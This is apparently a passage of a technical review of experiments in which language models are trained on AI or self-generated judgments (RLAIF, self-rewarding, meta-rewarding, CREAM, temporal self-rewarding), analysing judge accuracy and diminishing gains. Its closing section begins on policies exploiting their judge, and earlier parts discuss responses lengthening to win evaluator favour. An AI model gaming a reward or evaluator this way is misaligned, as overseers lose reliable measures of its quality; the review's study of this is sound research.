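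$$\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(\text{agreement} - \tfrac{1}{2})\big).$$

The Large judge's 78.0 percent gives ρ ≈ 0.77, and the XS judge's 62.7 percent gives ρ ≈ 0.39. The gain in quality is proportional to ρ at equal selection pressure, so the Large judge should have produced about twice the XS judge's gain.

Win rates compress differences in quality, and one can work out by how much. Suppose the quality of each policy's summaries is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and training raises the average by Δ. The trained policy then wins with probability

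$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A win rate of 68 percent corresponds to Δ = 0.66σ. Twice that gain would give a win rate of 82 percent. So compression turns a doubling into 14 points, but the observed difference was 3 points, and 71 percent corresponds to a gain only 18 percent larger. Disagreement among raters would make both gains look smaller without changing their ratio.

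The test set doesn't explain the gap between the two judges either, although it makes both look better than they are. Lee and colleagues measured agreement for summaries only on pairs where the human annotator had reported high confidence, which are presumably the easy ones. If these were the quarter of all pairs with the largest differences in quality, the same agreement figures would imply much lower correlations, about 0.43 and 0.20, but the Large judge's would still be about twice as high.

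The reward model explains more. The one trained on the Large judge's labels agreed with held-out human preferences 74.2 percent of the time, compared with 66.4 percent for the one trained on the XS judge's labels. These convert to correlations of 0.69 and 0.49, a ratio of 1.4 instead of 2. At that ratio, the Large judge's policy should have won about 74 percent of comparisons. Given the margin of error implied by the p-value of 0.07, the true difference between the policies is between zero and about six points, so 74 percent is just about compatible with the raters' results.

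The reward model trained on the XS judge's labels was therefore more accurate than the labels themselves, and probably on a harder test, since the researchers applied the high-confidence filter only when testing judges. Random errors tend to average out when a model learns from tens of thousands of labels. Many of the XS judge's errors were probably close to random because it often chose a summary by its position. Lee and colleagues showed each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often the judge preferred the same position both times. The Large judge did so for 18 percent of pairs, Small for 21 percent and XS for 56 percent. When XS did this, it nearly always chose whichever summary came second.

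Averaging over the two orders turns such a verdict into a soft label near 50:50. The agreement measure then rounds the label to a winner, which will be wrong about half the time. If we treat these pairs as coin flips, the XS judge must have been right on 79 percent of the pairs where it was consistent, and the Large judge on 84 percent. But the reward model learns from the soft label, and a 50:50 label only trains it to score the two summaries about equally. Much of the XS judge's apparent inaccuracy therefore comes from pairs where its averaged label barely favored either summary. Nobody has tested this explanation on the PaLM 2 labels, but it fits both the small gap in win rates and the accuracy of the reward model.

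Agreement with human preferences may also be an unreliable measure of a reward model. For helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels agreed with held-out human preferences 76.0 percent of the time and the one trained on AI labels 67.8 percent, yet the resulting policies beat the baseline at nearly the same rate (64 and 63 percent). For harmlessness, the model trained on human labels again agreed more often, but its policy was clearly worse. The held-out labels come from the same pool as the human training labels, so that model may agree more often partly because it has learned the annotators' habits.

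### Small differences in the prompt

Lee and colleagues directly tested whether better labels make a better policy by giving the Large judge two prompts. A prompt that only asked for the better summary produced 76.1 percent agreement. One that defined coherence, accuracy and coverage, and asked for reasoning first, produced 78.0 percent. Raters preferred the policy trained on labels from the detailed prompt 59 percent of the time, or 55 percent after correction for length.

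That is a surprisingly large effect for 1.9 points of agreement. By the Gaussian arithmetic, the win rate should have been about 51 percent. The reward model behind the preferred policy was the less accurate of the two on held-out preferences, so accuracy is an unlikely cause. The detailed prompt may have changed the judge's criteria in a way that raters happened to like. Chance may also have played a part. The policy from the detailed prompt beat the baseline 67 percent of the time in this experiment, while what appears to be the same recipe won 71 percent in the main results. That four-point gap is larger than the difference between the Large and XS judges.

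Lee and colleagues caution that two policies are too few for a general conclusion. Their other prompting results show that agreement can vary considerably even when the judge's size is fixed. Adding eight worked examples to the Large judge's detailed prompt lowered agreement to 69.8 percent, below the Small judge's best. Sampling 16 chains of reasoning and averaging the verdicts also lowered it, to as little as 72.8 percent, although a similar procedure had helped Bai and colleagues slightly.

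How the policy received the judge's verdicts mattered more than the judge's size. When the XS judge scored each summary directly during reinforcement learning, the win rate rose from 68 to 74 percent. That corresponds to a 37 percent larger gain, about twice the improvement from switching to the Large judge's labels. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the reward model going stale and to information lost in distilling the judge into it. They did not try direct scoring with the Large judge, which would have shown whether a better judge matters more without a reward model.

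Direct scoring also produced the only result in which the judge and the starting policy were the same checkpoint. On helpful dialogue, raters preferred the trained model to its starting point 66 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the policy trained on the Large judge's labels. Lee and colleagues give no length-corrected figure for the self-judged model, but the correction for the other policy was small, from 63 to 61 percent. This was one round of training with one small model, but it shows that a model can gain from its own judgments without a larger model being involved.

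### Judges with 125 million parameters

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, included much smaller judges. They trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter policy on preference labels from each of four judges: OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4. The first three gave nearly equal results. GPT-4, by far the strongest model, sometimes gave worse results than OPT-125M.

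The judges differed in training as well as size. The three smaller ones had been trained with DPO on human preferences for the same kind of dialogue and scored responses with DPO's implicit reward, while GPT-4 had only a prompt. A small model trained on people's choices and then used to label more pairs is closer to the reward model in ordinary RLHF than to a judge working from written principles. Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning on labels removes much of the difference between large and small judges, and the same probably happened here.

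Tao and Li also held the judge at 125 million parameters and varied the policy from 1.3 to 13 billion. The larger policies ended up with higher scores from a large separate reward model (the paper's "gold reward"). At each size, policies trained on the tiny judge's labels scored about as well as those trained on human labels. As a check, they asked GPT-4 to compare responses to 100 prompts for each of five policies, and the two kinds of label performed roughly equally.

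The tiny judge agreed with the human labels on only 60.6 percent of pairs. To see how so poor a judge could train so good a policy, Tao and Li split its labels by whether they matched the human ones and trained on each part separately:

| Labels used for training | Agreement with humans | Gold reward | Gain over the untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6% | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Matching only | 100% | 4.78 | 2.56 |
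| Contradicting only | 0% | 4.01 | 1.79 |

Training on labels that all contradict the human annotators still produced more than two thirds of the gain. Tao and Li attribute this to unreliable human labels. On the contradicted pairs, the gold reward matched the tiny judge's label 44.3 percent of the time and the human label 55.7 percent. The two sets of labels differ only on those pairs, which are 39.4 percent of the total, so measured against the gold reward, the human labels were more accurate overall by just 0.394 × (55.7 − 44.3), or 4.5 points. The judge erred mostly when the two responses were close in quality, and errors on such pairs do little harm.

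The fine-tuning before DPO is a simpler explanation for much of the result. The gains in the table are measured from an untuned model, which the recipe first fine-tunes on the preferred response from each pair. Either response would teach it to answer like an assistant. The last two rows compare labels that always match the annotators with labels that never do, and they differ by 0.77, out of a total gain of about 2.6. Only this difference depends on the judge. Judges of different sizes fall well between these extremes, so the experiment could hardly have found a large effect of judge size even if one exists.

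Careful prompting can also help a small judge. In *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle* (2024), a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model answers the question itself, criticises the candidate responses by comparing them with its own answer, and then picks one. Policies trained on labels from the 13-billion and 70-billion versions both improved on benchmarks.

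### Is the gain only distillation?

A policy trained with a stronger judge may improve for reasons other than the judge's verdicts. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that many open models had been fine-tuned to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained on the stronger GPT-4's judgements of their responses. The feedback stage might look effective only because the fine-tuning stage had used a weaker teacher.

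To test this, they took user prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and used them to train several open base models. In the standard recipe, a base model was first trained to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10 percent of the prompts, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the remaining prompts. This beat imitating GPT-3.5 on all the prompts, usually by more than 10 points of win rate. But imitating GPT-4's answers on all the prompts, with no preference training, did as well as the standard recipe or better for every base model. When GPT-4 both wrote the supervised answers and acted as the judge, preference training added little or nothing. Experiments with Anthropic's Claude in place of GPT-4 gave the same result.

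Imitation beat AI feedback even though the test favoured AI feedback. The same model, with the same prompt, was the judge in both training and the final evaluation, so the policies trained with AI feedback had learned from exactly the preferences that decided their score.

Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible reason with a toy problem of 100 possible responses, in which a teacher's responses centre on the 80th percentile of quality and a student's on the 40th. If the student's quality has a standard deviation of 10 percentile points (an invented figure), about one of its responses in 30,000 reaches the teacher's average. A judge can only choose among the student's responses, so even a perfect judge will rarely find one that good. This is the coverage problem from the theory of sharpening. Training the student to imitate the teacher moves it to the teacher's level directly.

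A further experiment suggests that the base model matters more than which model wrote the responses the judge compares. Llama 7B had gained little from AI feedback and Mistral 7B a lot, so the researchers swapped their preference data. Llama reached a win rate of 47.6 percent when trained on comparisons of Mistral's responses, against 45.0 percent with its own. Mistral reached 68.5 percent with Llama's responses, against 71.1 percent with its own. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so both changes could be noise, and the gap between the models remained above 20 points.

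If researchers study scaling by strengthening the judge but leave the supervised data unchanged, the policy may improve because the judge is now further ahead of the teacher that wrote the data. Imitating the stronger model might have worked as well with less computation, since comparing two responses can take more computation than writing one. Sharma and colleagues still expect AI feedback to be worthwhile when the policy's own samples include good responses and the judge's labels are accurate. They also warn against extending their result to human feedback, because people find comparing answers easier than writing excellent ones.

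Their cheaper alternative requires a stronger model to imitate, which is unavailable to developers training the most capable model and to a model that judges itself. The critique therefore doesn't undermine Lee and colleagues' helpfulness result, because the judge was the starting policy, and training that model to imitate its own unselected answers would have changed nothing. Their summarisation results are more vulnerable to it because the baseline was trained to imitate summaries by Reddit users. Raters preferred the RLAIF policy's summaries to the Reddit users' summaries 79 percent of the time, so the supervised data were weak. Testing the policy against a baseline trained on the judge's own summaries would show how much of its 71 percent win rate remains.

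### A small model marking its own answers

A more recent experiment compares self-judging with larger judges on harder tasks. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on medical consultation and scientific questions. Every question comes with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. The judge reads the question, the answer and one criterion, and replies "True" or "False". The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

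The method's novelty lies in dividing this reward among the words of the answer. Let $e_t$ be the vector that represents token *t* inside the judge, and $g_t$ the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to that vector. Their product estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict, and a softmax with temperature τ turns the estimates into shares of the reward *r*:

$$r_t = \alpha_t\, r, \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(g_t^\top e_t/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(g_k^\top e_k/\tau)}.$$

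By default, the judge is a frozen copy of the starting policy. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest policy, with three larger judges. A separate model with 30 billion parameters graded the results:

| Benchmark | Untrained policy | Judge: frozen copy of itself (1.5B) | Judge: Qwen2.5-7B | Judge: Llama-3.1-8B | Judge: Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 32.2 | 44.5 | 45.3 | 43.7 | 45.9 |
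| RaR-Medicine | 27.7 | 35.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 36.3 |
| ResearchQA | 41.2 | 55.0 | 55.6 | 56.8 | 55.4 |
| RaR-Science | 36.2 | 43.3 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 43.5 |

Averaged over the four benchmarks, self-judging achieved 94 percent of the gain from a judge twenty times larger. Scores on each benchmark differed by at most 2.2 points between judges, and without error bars we can't tell whether any of the differences are real. The 30-billion-parameter judge may have had an advantage, since the final grader seems to have been the same model.

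The small judge is probably good enough because it has a rubric. A model needs medical knowledge to decide which of two answers about chest pain is better, but it mostly just needs to read to check whether an answer tells the user to call an ambulance. Krumdick and colleagues found something similar when they gave judges an expert's reference answer. The criteria also bring outside information into training for every question, even though the policy and the judge start from the same weights. The experiment shows that a small model can apply criteria to its own answers, but it doesn't test whether a small model could have written those criteria.

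In the paper's main results each policy judges itself, so the policy and the judge change size together. These are the averages over the four benchmarks:

| Policy and judge | Before | After | Gain | Gain with a second grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4 | 51.6 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 59.7 | 5.4 | 3.5 |

The larger models finish higher because they start higher. The smallest model gains the most, perhaps because it had the most left to learn, but it also comes from a different family. The larger of the two Llama models gains slightly more than the smaller under one grader and hardly any more under the other. The absolute gap that Song and colleagues measured without training was similarly flat across model sizes. Two sizes from one family are weak evidence, but they don't suggest that self-judging gains grow quickly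 with scale.

The contribution of the token-by-token rewards is less certain than the paper suggests. In its comparison of ways to divide the reward, the row for ordinary training with undivided rewards mistakenly lists the untrained model's scores. According to the main results, ordinary training scores 39.5 on HealthBench, slightly above two simpler ways of dividing the reward (38.7 and 38.0) but below the full method (44.5).

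### Constitutional AI with eight billion parameters

Small models can also fail at this kind of training. Xue Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's original. In the supervised phase, Zhang fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on about 10,000 of its own rewritten answers. Zhang then used DPO to train it on 5,000 preferences between pairs of its own responses.

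The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71 to 42 percent. Helpfulness fell from 6.05 to 5.46 on a ten-point scale, with most of the loss in the second turn of a conversation. Some outputs also degenerated, with the model finishing its answer and then repeatedly wishing the user a great day with a smiley.

Zhang concludes that self-improvement is an emergent ability that small models lack. The experiment can't establish this because it tested only one model size. It also used GPT-4o, rather than the small model, to choose between responses. According to Zhang, the repetition began before any judging, when fine-tuning taught the model to imitate strings of emojis in its rewritten answers. So the model's weakness was in writing training examples, and using a stronger judge later did not correct the problem.

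The loss of helpfulness may also have little to do with size. Bai and colleagues balanced AI labels for harmlessness with human comparisons for helpfulness. Zhang used only harmful prompts and rewarded only the less harmful response, which would push a model of any size towards refusing. Zhang proposes having another model clean the rewritten answers before fine-tuning. If that stopped the repetition in the eight-billion-parameter model, the cause would have been flaws in those answers, which larger models may produce less often.

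## Training experiments over several rounds of self-judging

If a model improves after a round of training on its own judgments, the improved model can write and judge the answers for another round. Yuan, Pang and colleagues established this method in 2024 with Llama 2 70B, an open model now long out of date. Most later experiments vary the method, either to find out why the gains shrink over successive rounds or to keep them from shrinking.

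### The self-rewarding loop

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues first fine-tuned the pretrained model on 3,200 instructions with good human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model wrote the gradings, and the researchers kept only those that ranked responses in the same order as human annotators had. They call the fine-tuned model M1.

In each round, a separate fixed model writes new prompts. The current model answers each prompt four times and grades every answer three times. The grading prompt asks for a short justification and a score out of five, with a point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. A program averages the grades, pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, and discards the pair if the scores are equal. DPO then trains the model on the pairs, and the trained model answers and grades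 in the next round.

Yuan and colleagues count M1 as the first of three iterations, so they ran only two rounds of self-judging:

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds of self-judging | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Judge agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average response length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares answers to 805 prompts. Responses more than doubled in length, and language-model evaluators tend to favour long answers, so length may account for an unknown part of the gain. The researchers also compared responses to 50 instructions without knowing which model had written each one, and their preferences followed the same trend.

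Most of the judge's improvement came before the self-judging rounds began. Fine-tuning on instructions alone gave 65.1 percent agreement, and adding the grading examples raised it to 78.7 percent. Two rounds of self-judging then added 3 points. Under the Gaussian assumptions, these three agreement rates correspond to correlations with true quality of 0.46, 0.78 and 0.84. With 541 test examples, the standard error is roughly 1.7 points, so the 3-point gain could be partly chance. If the gain is real, it is interesting because the pairs the model made for itself contained no examples of grading. Yuan and colleagues think the model graded better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

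Despite its name, the loop also relied on an outside judge. The researchers used Claude 2, a model from another company, to compare successive checkpoints within each round and decide when to stop training.

Accuracy on tests with an answer key fell between M1 and M3, from 60.3 to 57.7 percent on GSM8K and from 57.5 to 53.1 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Yuan and colleagues point out that their training prompts were mostly unrelated to such tasks. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes self-rewarding as weak in mathematics and proposes that the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers.

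Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings. They had tried only one setting, and they did not establish how the improvement depends on the number of rounds or the ability of the starting model.

### Training the judge as well

Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, suspected that the gains run out because the loop doesn't train the judge directly. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own judgments.

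The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every response 11 times. For each prompt, a program picked the response whose scores varied most. The model then compared its judgments of that response in pairs, in both orders, and the program turned the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. DPO training on the best and worst judgments taught the model to judge, while training on ordinary pairs of responses taught it to answer.

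Wu and colleagues also changed how the program chose the ordinary pairs, to stop responses from getting longer. Among responses with scores near the top, it preferred the shortest, and among those near the bottom, it rejected the longest. They applied the same rule to a self-rewarding baseline without a meta-judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates, AlpacaEval's estimate of how often GPT-4 would prefer the model's answer if both answers were equally long:

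| Round | Self-rewarding | With judge training |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
| 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

These gains remain after controlling for response length. The final win rate without this correction is almost identical (39.45 percent), and the average response grew only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters. But the baseline gained 10 of the 14 points without any judge training, so the meta-judge added about four. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark with harder prompts, the final scores were 29.1 percent with judge training and 27.3 percent without, each with a margin of error of about two points, so the benefit there is uncertain.

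It is also doubtful that better judging produced those four points. Wu and colleagues had each judge pick the best and worst of seven responses from the original model, then checked whether GPT-4 agreed. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with the trained judge 64.5 percent of the time and with the baseline's judge 64.4 percent. On 170 pairs that GPT-4 chose, the figures were 57.4 and 53.0 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreement with human rankings improved only temporarily.

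Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds. In the second round, the meta-judge chose the judgment with the higher score 98 percent of the time, up from 63 percent in the first. It also became more likely to choose the judgment it was shown first. Training on these choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5.

Wu and colleagues tried one round with a larger outside judge, and it did not help. They used Starling-RM-34B, a reward model about four times the size of the policy, to choose the response pairs. The length-controlled win rate fell slightly, to 24.6 percent. They suspect that this reward model favours long answers.

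### Why the preference signal fades

Preference training learns from the difference between the chosen response and the rejected one. In the Gaussian model used earlier, the response with the best of *n* scores exceeds the one with the worst in true quality by an average of

$$2\rho\sigma m_n.$$

As the responses become more uniformly good, σ shrinks, and this difference with it.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding with Llama-3.1-8B. They had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected responses in every round, and the gap between the scores shrank ninefold. Each prompt always had seven responses, so ρσ, the product of the judge's accuracy and the spread in response quality, must have fallen by about that factor on GPT-4o-mini's scale. It seems unlikely that the judge became nine times less accurate, since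 Yuan and colleagues saw accuracy rise slightly. Most of the fall is therefore probably in the spread, although a scale that stops at five also compresses differences between good answers.

Similar pairs also affect DPO directly. For one pair, the gradient of its loss is

$$-\beta\,(1-p)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big),$$

where *p* is the probability that DPO's implicit reward gives to the judge's preferred order. Wang, Wang and colleagues prove that the last bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. As these representations converge, the two gradients cancel and the pair teaches the model almost nothing.

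They describe the result as a collapse of training, which is too strong for their own data. Their baseline's win rate on AlpacaEval rose in all four rounds, to 11.0, 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 percent, though the later gains were smaller than the early ones. The theorem also doesn't establish how similar two responses must be before learning stops, because the constant in its bound depends on the pair.

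When scores bunch together, the remaining differences between responses are harder to detect. Suppose a model always gives two responses either four or five points, and gives five to the better one in 90 percent of its judgments and to the other in 80 percent. Averaging 11 judgments of each would still rank the better response higher only about 75 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Wu and colleagues found that ties were common with the five-point scale and suggest using more detailed scores or comparing responses directly.

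The judge may also fall behind the policy. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the policy's win rate doubled while the judge's agreement rose by 3 points. In Wu and colleagues' baseline, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 on the 170 pairs showed no trend over four rounds. Win rate and agreement can't be compared directly, so these results don't measure how far behind the judge falls. Still, if the policy's mistakes get harder to find, as Song and colleagues' tests of different generators with different judges suggest, the judge has to improve just to stay equally useful.

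### Discounting verdicts that change between rounds

When a model must choose between two equally good responses, its choice is mostly noise, but DPO treats it as certain. In *CREAM*, Wang, He and colleagues (2024) tried to give such choices less weight by checking whether the previous round's model would have made them too.

The Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, with about 7 billion parameters, were too weak to grade responses through a prompt, and performance fell in the first round when they did. The experiments instead used DPO's implicit reward, which is the amount by which training so far has raised a response's log-probability. This reward is higher for responses that earlier training made more likely, so each round tends to push the model further in the same direction and reinforce any early mistakes.

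CREAM has the current model and its predecessor each rank five responses to every prompt. The consistency *C* is the average share of pairs that both models put in the same order. Training then gives weight *C* to the current model's preferred order and 1 − *C* to the reverse:

$$-C\log p-(1-C)\log(1-p).$$

The loss is lowest at *p* = *C*. With *C* = 0.73, the value for Llama-3 in the first round, training aims for a preference of 73 percent, whereas an ordinary DPO label keeps pushing it towards 100 percent. For a similar reason, Bai and colleagues clamped their labels to limit the judge's confidence.

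The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks of science, everyday reasoning and mathematics. All five have answer keys, so no language model evaluated the results. The external judge was a separate reward model, supplemented with correct answers from the benchmarks' training data.

| Model and judge | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, itself | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
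| Llama-3, itself with CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3, external | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Llama-2, itself | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2, itself with CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama-2, external | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

For Llama-2, the judge was the main problem. The same policy gained almost 10 points in one round with a good judge, while CREAM mostly just prevented the damage from a bad one. For Llama-3, the external judge helped more than CREAM in the first round, but accuracy with that judge then fell and CREAM finished ahead, so a better judge alone didn't sustain the gains. Wang, He and colleagues also extended their runs to five preference rounds and report that CREAM helped prevent the model from degenerating.

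It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from checking consistency. A simpler version, with a fixed value of *C* chosen by hand, gave Llama-2 nearly the whole benefit (49.9 percent after two rounds) but Llama-3 only a small part of it (81.3 percent). High consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. Consistency reached 0.92 in CREAM's second round, but a model that training changes only slightly will rank responses much as its predecessor did, whether or not those rankings are right. CREAM's judge ranked responses more accurately than the baseline's, but its accuracy was still no higher than 70 percent.

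### Pairs drawn from past and future models

Wang, Wang and colleagues changed which responses the judge compares without modifying the judge. In their method, Temporal Self-Rewarding, the current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven responses, and the current model scores all 14. The chosen response is the current model's highest-scoring one, and the rejected response is the lowest-scoring of all 14. The original model doesn't improve, so bad examples remain available.

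DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more responses. If the current model scores one of them above its own best response, the new response replaces the chosen one. The researchers then train the current model on the improved pairs. Because each round includes two DPO runs, they compared two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding to keep the computation similar.

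These are win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the evaluator:

| Round | Ordinary self-rewarding | Past responses only | Past and future responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 11.6% | 19.1% |
| 2 | 15.7% | 19.7% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 17.1% | 27.2% | not run |
| 4 | 19.7% | 29.1% | not run |

The middle column is the best test of the fading-signal explanation. In the first round, the current and original models are the same, so adding past responses should make little difference, and it makes almost none. By the third round, the difference is 10 points. The model judges itself in both columns, so a shortage of contrasting responses must have limited the ordinary loop.

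Part of the full method's advantage comes from its longer responses, since its lead over ordinary self-rewarding falls from 9.8 to 8.0 points on the length-controlled measure. Rejecting an early model's answers might also reward superficial differences from that model, and GPT-4o might score those differences highly too. But the full method also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 53.0 to 56.3 percent, compared with 55.0 percent for four ordinary rounds, so the gain is not only stylistic.

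When Wang, Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with AutoJ-13B, a model built for evaluation, both Temporal Self-Rewarding and the ordinary method improved significantly. Results with the 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ were about as good as with self-judging. Temporal Self-Rewarding beat the ordinary method with all three judges.

### Do larger models improve for more rounds?

Wang, Wang and colleagues also ran both methods on Llama models of three sizes. These are length-controlled win rates from each method's best round:

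| Parameters | Before | Ordinary self-rewarding | Temporal Self-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% | 27.9% |
| 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% | 38.7% |

The 3B model gained almost nothing. Ordinary self-rewarding added more points for the 70B model than for the 8B model (16 versus 11), but it multiplied the 70B model's odds of winning by a smaller factor (2.2 versus 2.6). A model seems to need a certain level of ability before self-judging works at all, and there is no clear sign that the gain keeps growing beyond that.

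Temporal Self-Rewarding scored 8 points higher than the ordinary method at 8B, but only 3 points higher at 70B. One possible reason is that a larger model's responses stay more varied under the ordinary method, which leaves less of a problem to fix. A model's best score doesn't show how many rounds it kept improving.

Lining up the separate experiments gives no relationship between size and the round at which gains stopped:

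| Experiment | Policy | Rounds of self-judging | Last round with a gain | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | 2 | 2 | GPT-4 |
| Wu and colleagues, baseline | Llama 3 8B | 4 | 4 | GPT-4 |
| Wu and colleagues, trained judge | Llama 3 8B | 4 | 4 | GPT-4 |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues, baseline | Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 4 | GPT-4o |
| Wang, He and colleagues, baseline | Llama 3, about 7B | 2 | 1 | Answer keys |
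| Wang, He and colleagues, baseline | Llama 2, about 7B | 2 | None | Answer keys |

In the first four rows, the models were still improving when the researchers stopped, so the number of rounds reflects the researchers' budget. Wu and colleagues' baseline gained only 0.6 points in its fourth round, and its Arena-Hard score had already begun to fall.

Whether a run keeps improving may depend more on the evaluator than on model size. In this table, every run evaluated by a language model was still improving at the end, while both runs evaluated with answer keys had stopped improving or got worse. The tasks and rewards also differed, so this comparison proves little. But Yuan and colleagues found the same split within one run, where GPT-4 preferred each new model even as the new models' accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell. Some of the later gains may therefore be improvements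 in style that appeal to a language model evaluator.

However, using a language model as the judge doesn't guarantee that scores keep rising. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) reports that AlpacaEval scores fell in the third round, both with its own method and with a prompted judge. For the Llama-3-8B policy trained with the prompted judge, the win rates with and without length control fell by between 2.6 and 4.9 points. The drop may have occurred because these experiments reused the same prompts in every round, whereas Wu and colleagues drew a new sample each time.

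In Song and colleagues' experiments, models from 7B to 72B parameters stopped improving after a similar number of rounds. This is still the most direct evidence on how model size affects self-judging over several rounds.

### Accurate self-judging without improvement

Chen and colleagues call the evaluator the bottleneck in every form of self-improvement they surveyed. If they are right, models that judge their own actions more accurately should improve more. Shi, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *S³Gym* with seven text-based games, including Minesweeper, Snake and Tetris. A program computed the true rewards, which the model could not see.

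At every step, the model chose an action and estimated the reward it would earn. After every three practice episodes, up to a total of 30, the researchers tested it on three episodes of a stricter version of the game. The model's weights did not change. Its experience carried over either as the raw history with its own scores or as a summary it wrote. The researchers ran seven models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash, on seven games with each kind of memory, for a total of 98 runs and 116,117 steps.

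The models and the program agreed on whether a step had earned a positive reward 88 percent of the time in Snake but 50 percent in Chess, which is no better than chance. Where agreement was high, it was partly because many steps earned nothing. Across all the games, the change in score at the next test had almost no correlation with this agreement (−0.01) or with how closely the models' estimates matched the size of the rewards (−0.02). Over whole runs, more accurate judges improved slightly less, if anything.

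The number of steps makes the accuracy figures precise, but the result is weaker than that number suggests because each run provides only ten changes in score, each between two averages of three episodes. Much of each change must be due to luck, which would hide a moderate relationship. The judgments also had little influence on what the model learned. With the raw history, a bad move stayed in the prompt with a score attached, whereas in the self-rewarding loop the judge decides which response training makes more likely.

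Shi and colleagues conclude that a model must also turn its judgments into rules it can act on. In Trust Evolution, a game of cooperation and betrayal, GPT-5.5 improved after summarising its experience as advice to always defect when the payoffs favour defecting. In Plants vs. Zombies, its summary recommended early defence and covering threatened lanes. This advice was sensible but too vague to help with a particular board, and the model's score fell.

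Self-rewarding training avoids this difficulty because DPO changes the probabilities without requiring the model to put the lesson into words. The null result is therefore weak evidence about training. Other experiments give better reasons to doubt that judgment quality is the only bottleneck. Wang, Wang and colleagues obtained much larger gains from a self-judging model by giving it more contrasting responses. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, two runs ended four points apart, although the two judges agreed with GPT-4 equally often afterward. Judgment was still decisive for Llama-2, which got worse when trained on its own verdicts and much better when trained on an external judge's.

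Shi and colleagues trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on its own practice episodes, keeping actions it had rated highly and removing or correcting the others. Over 19 updates, its score in Trust Evolution rose from 0 to a peak of 30, while its score in Plants vs. Zombies fell from 23 to 6 after the first update and stayed there. It never scored in Minesweeper, Tetris or the arithmetic game Nullify. Shi and colleagues suggest that practice produced too few successes to learn from. If so, even a perfect judge would have had almost nothing to select.

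## Experiments in which the model learns to exploit its judge

Training on a judge's scores can stop improving a model for two reasons. The judge may no longer be able to distinguish between the policy's responses, as in the later rounds of self-rewarding. Or the policy may learn to exploit the judge's errors, so that its scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. In both cases the score can eventually level off near its maximum, so a measure of quality that isn't used in training is needed to tell which has happened.

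### Scoring answers one at a time or together

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, ran into both problems when training a model to translate. They used GRPO, an algorithm in which the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt (here four) and learns from how each answer's score $r_i$ compares with the group's:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

If all four answers get the same score, none of them stands out and the prompt teaches the policy nothing.

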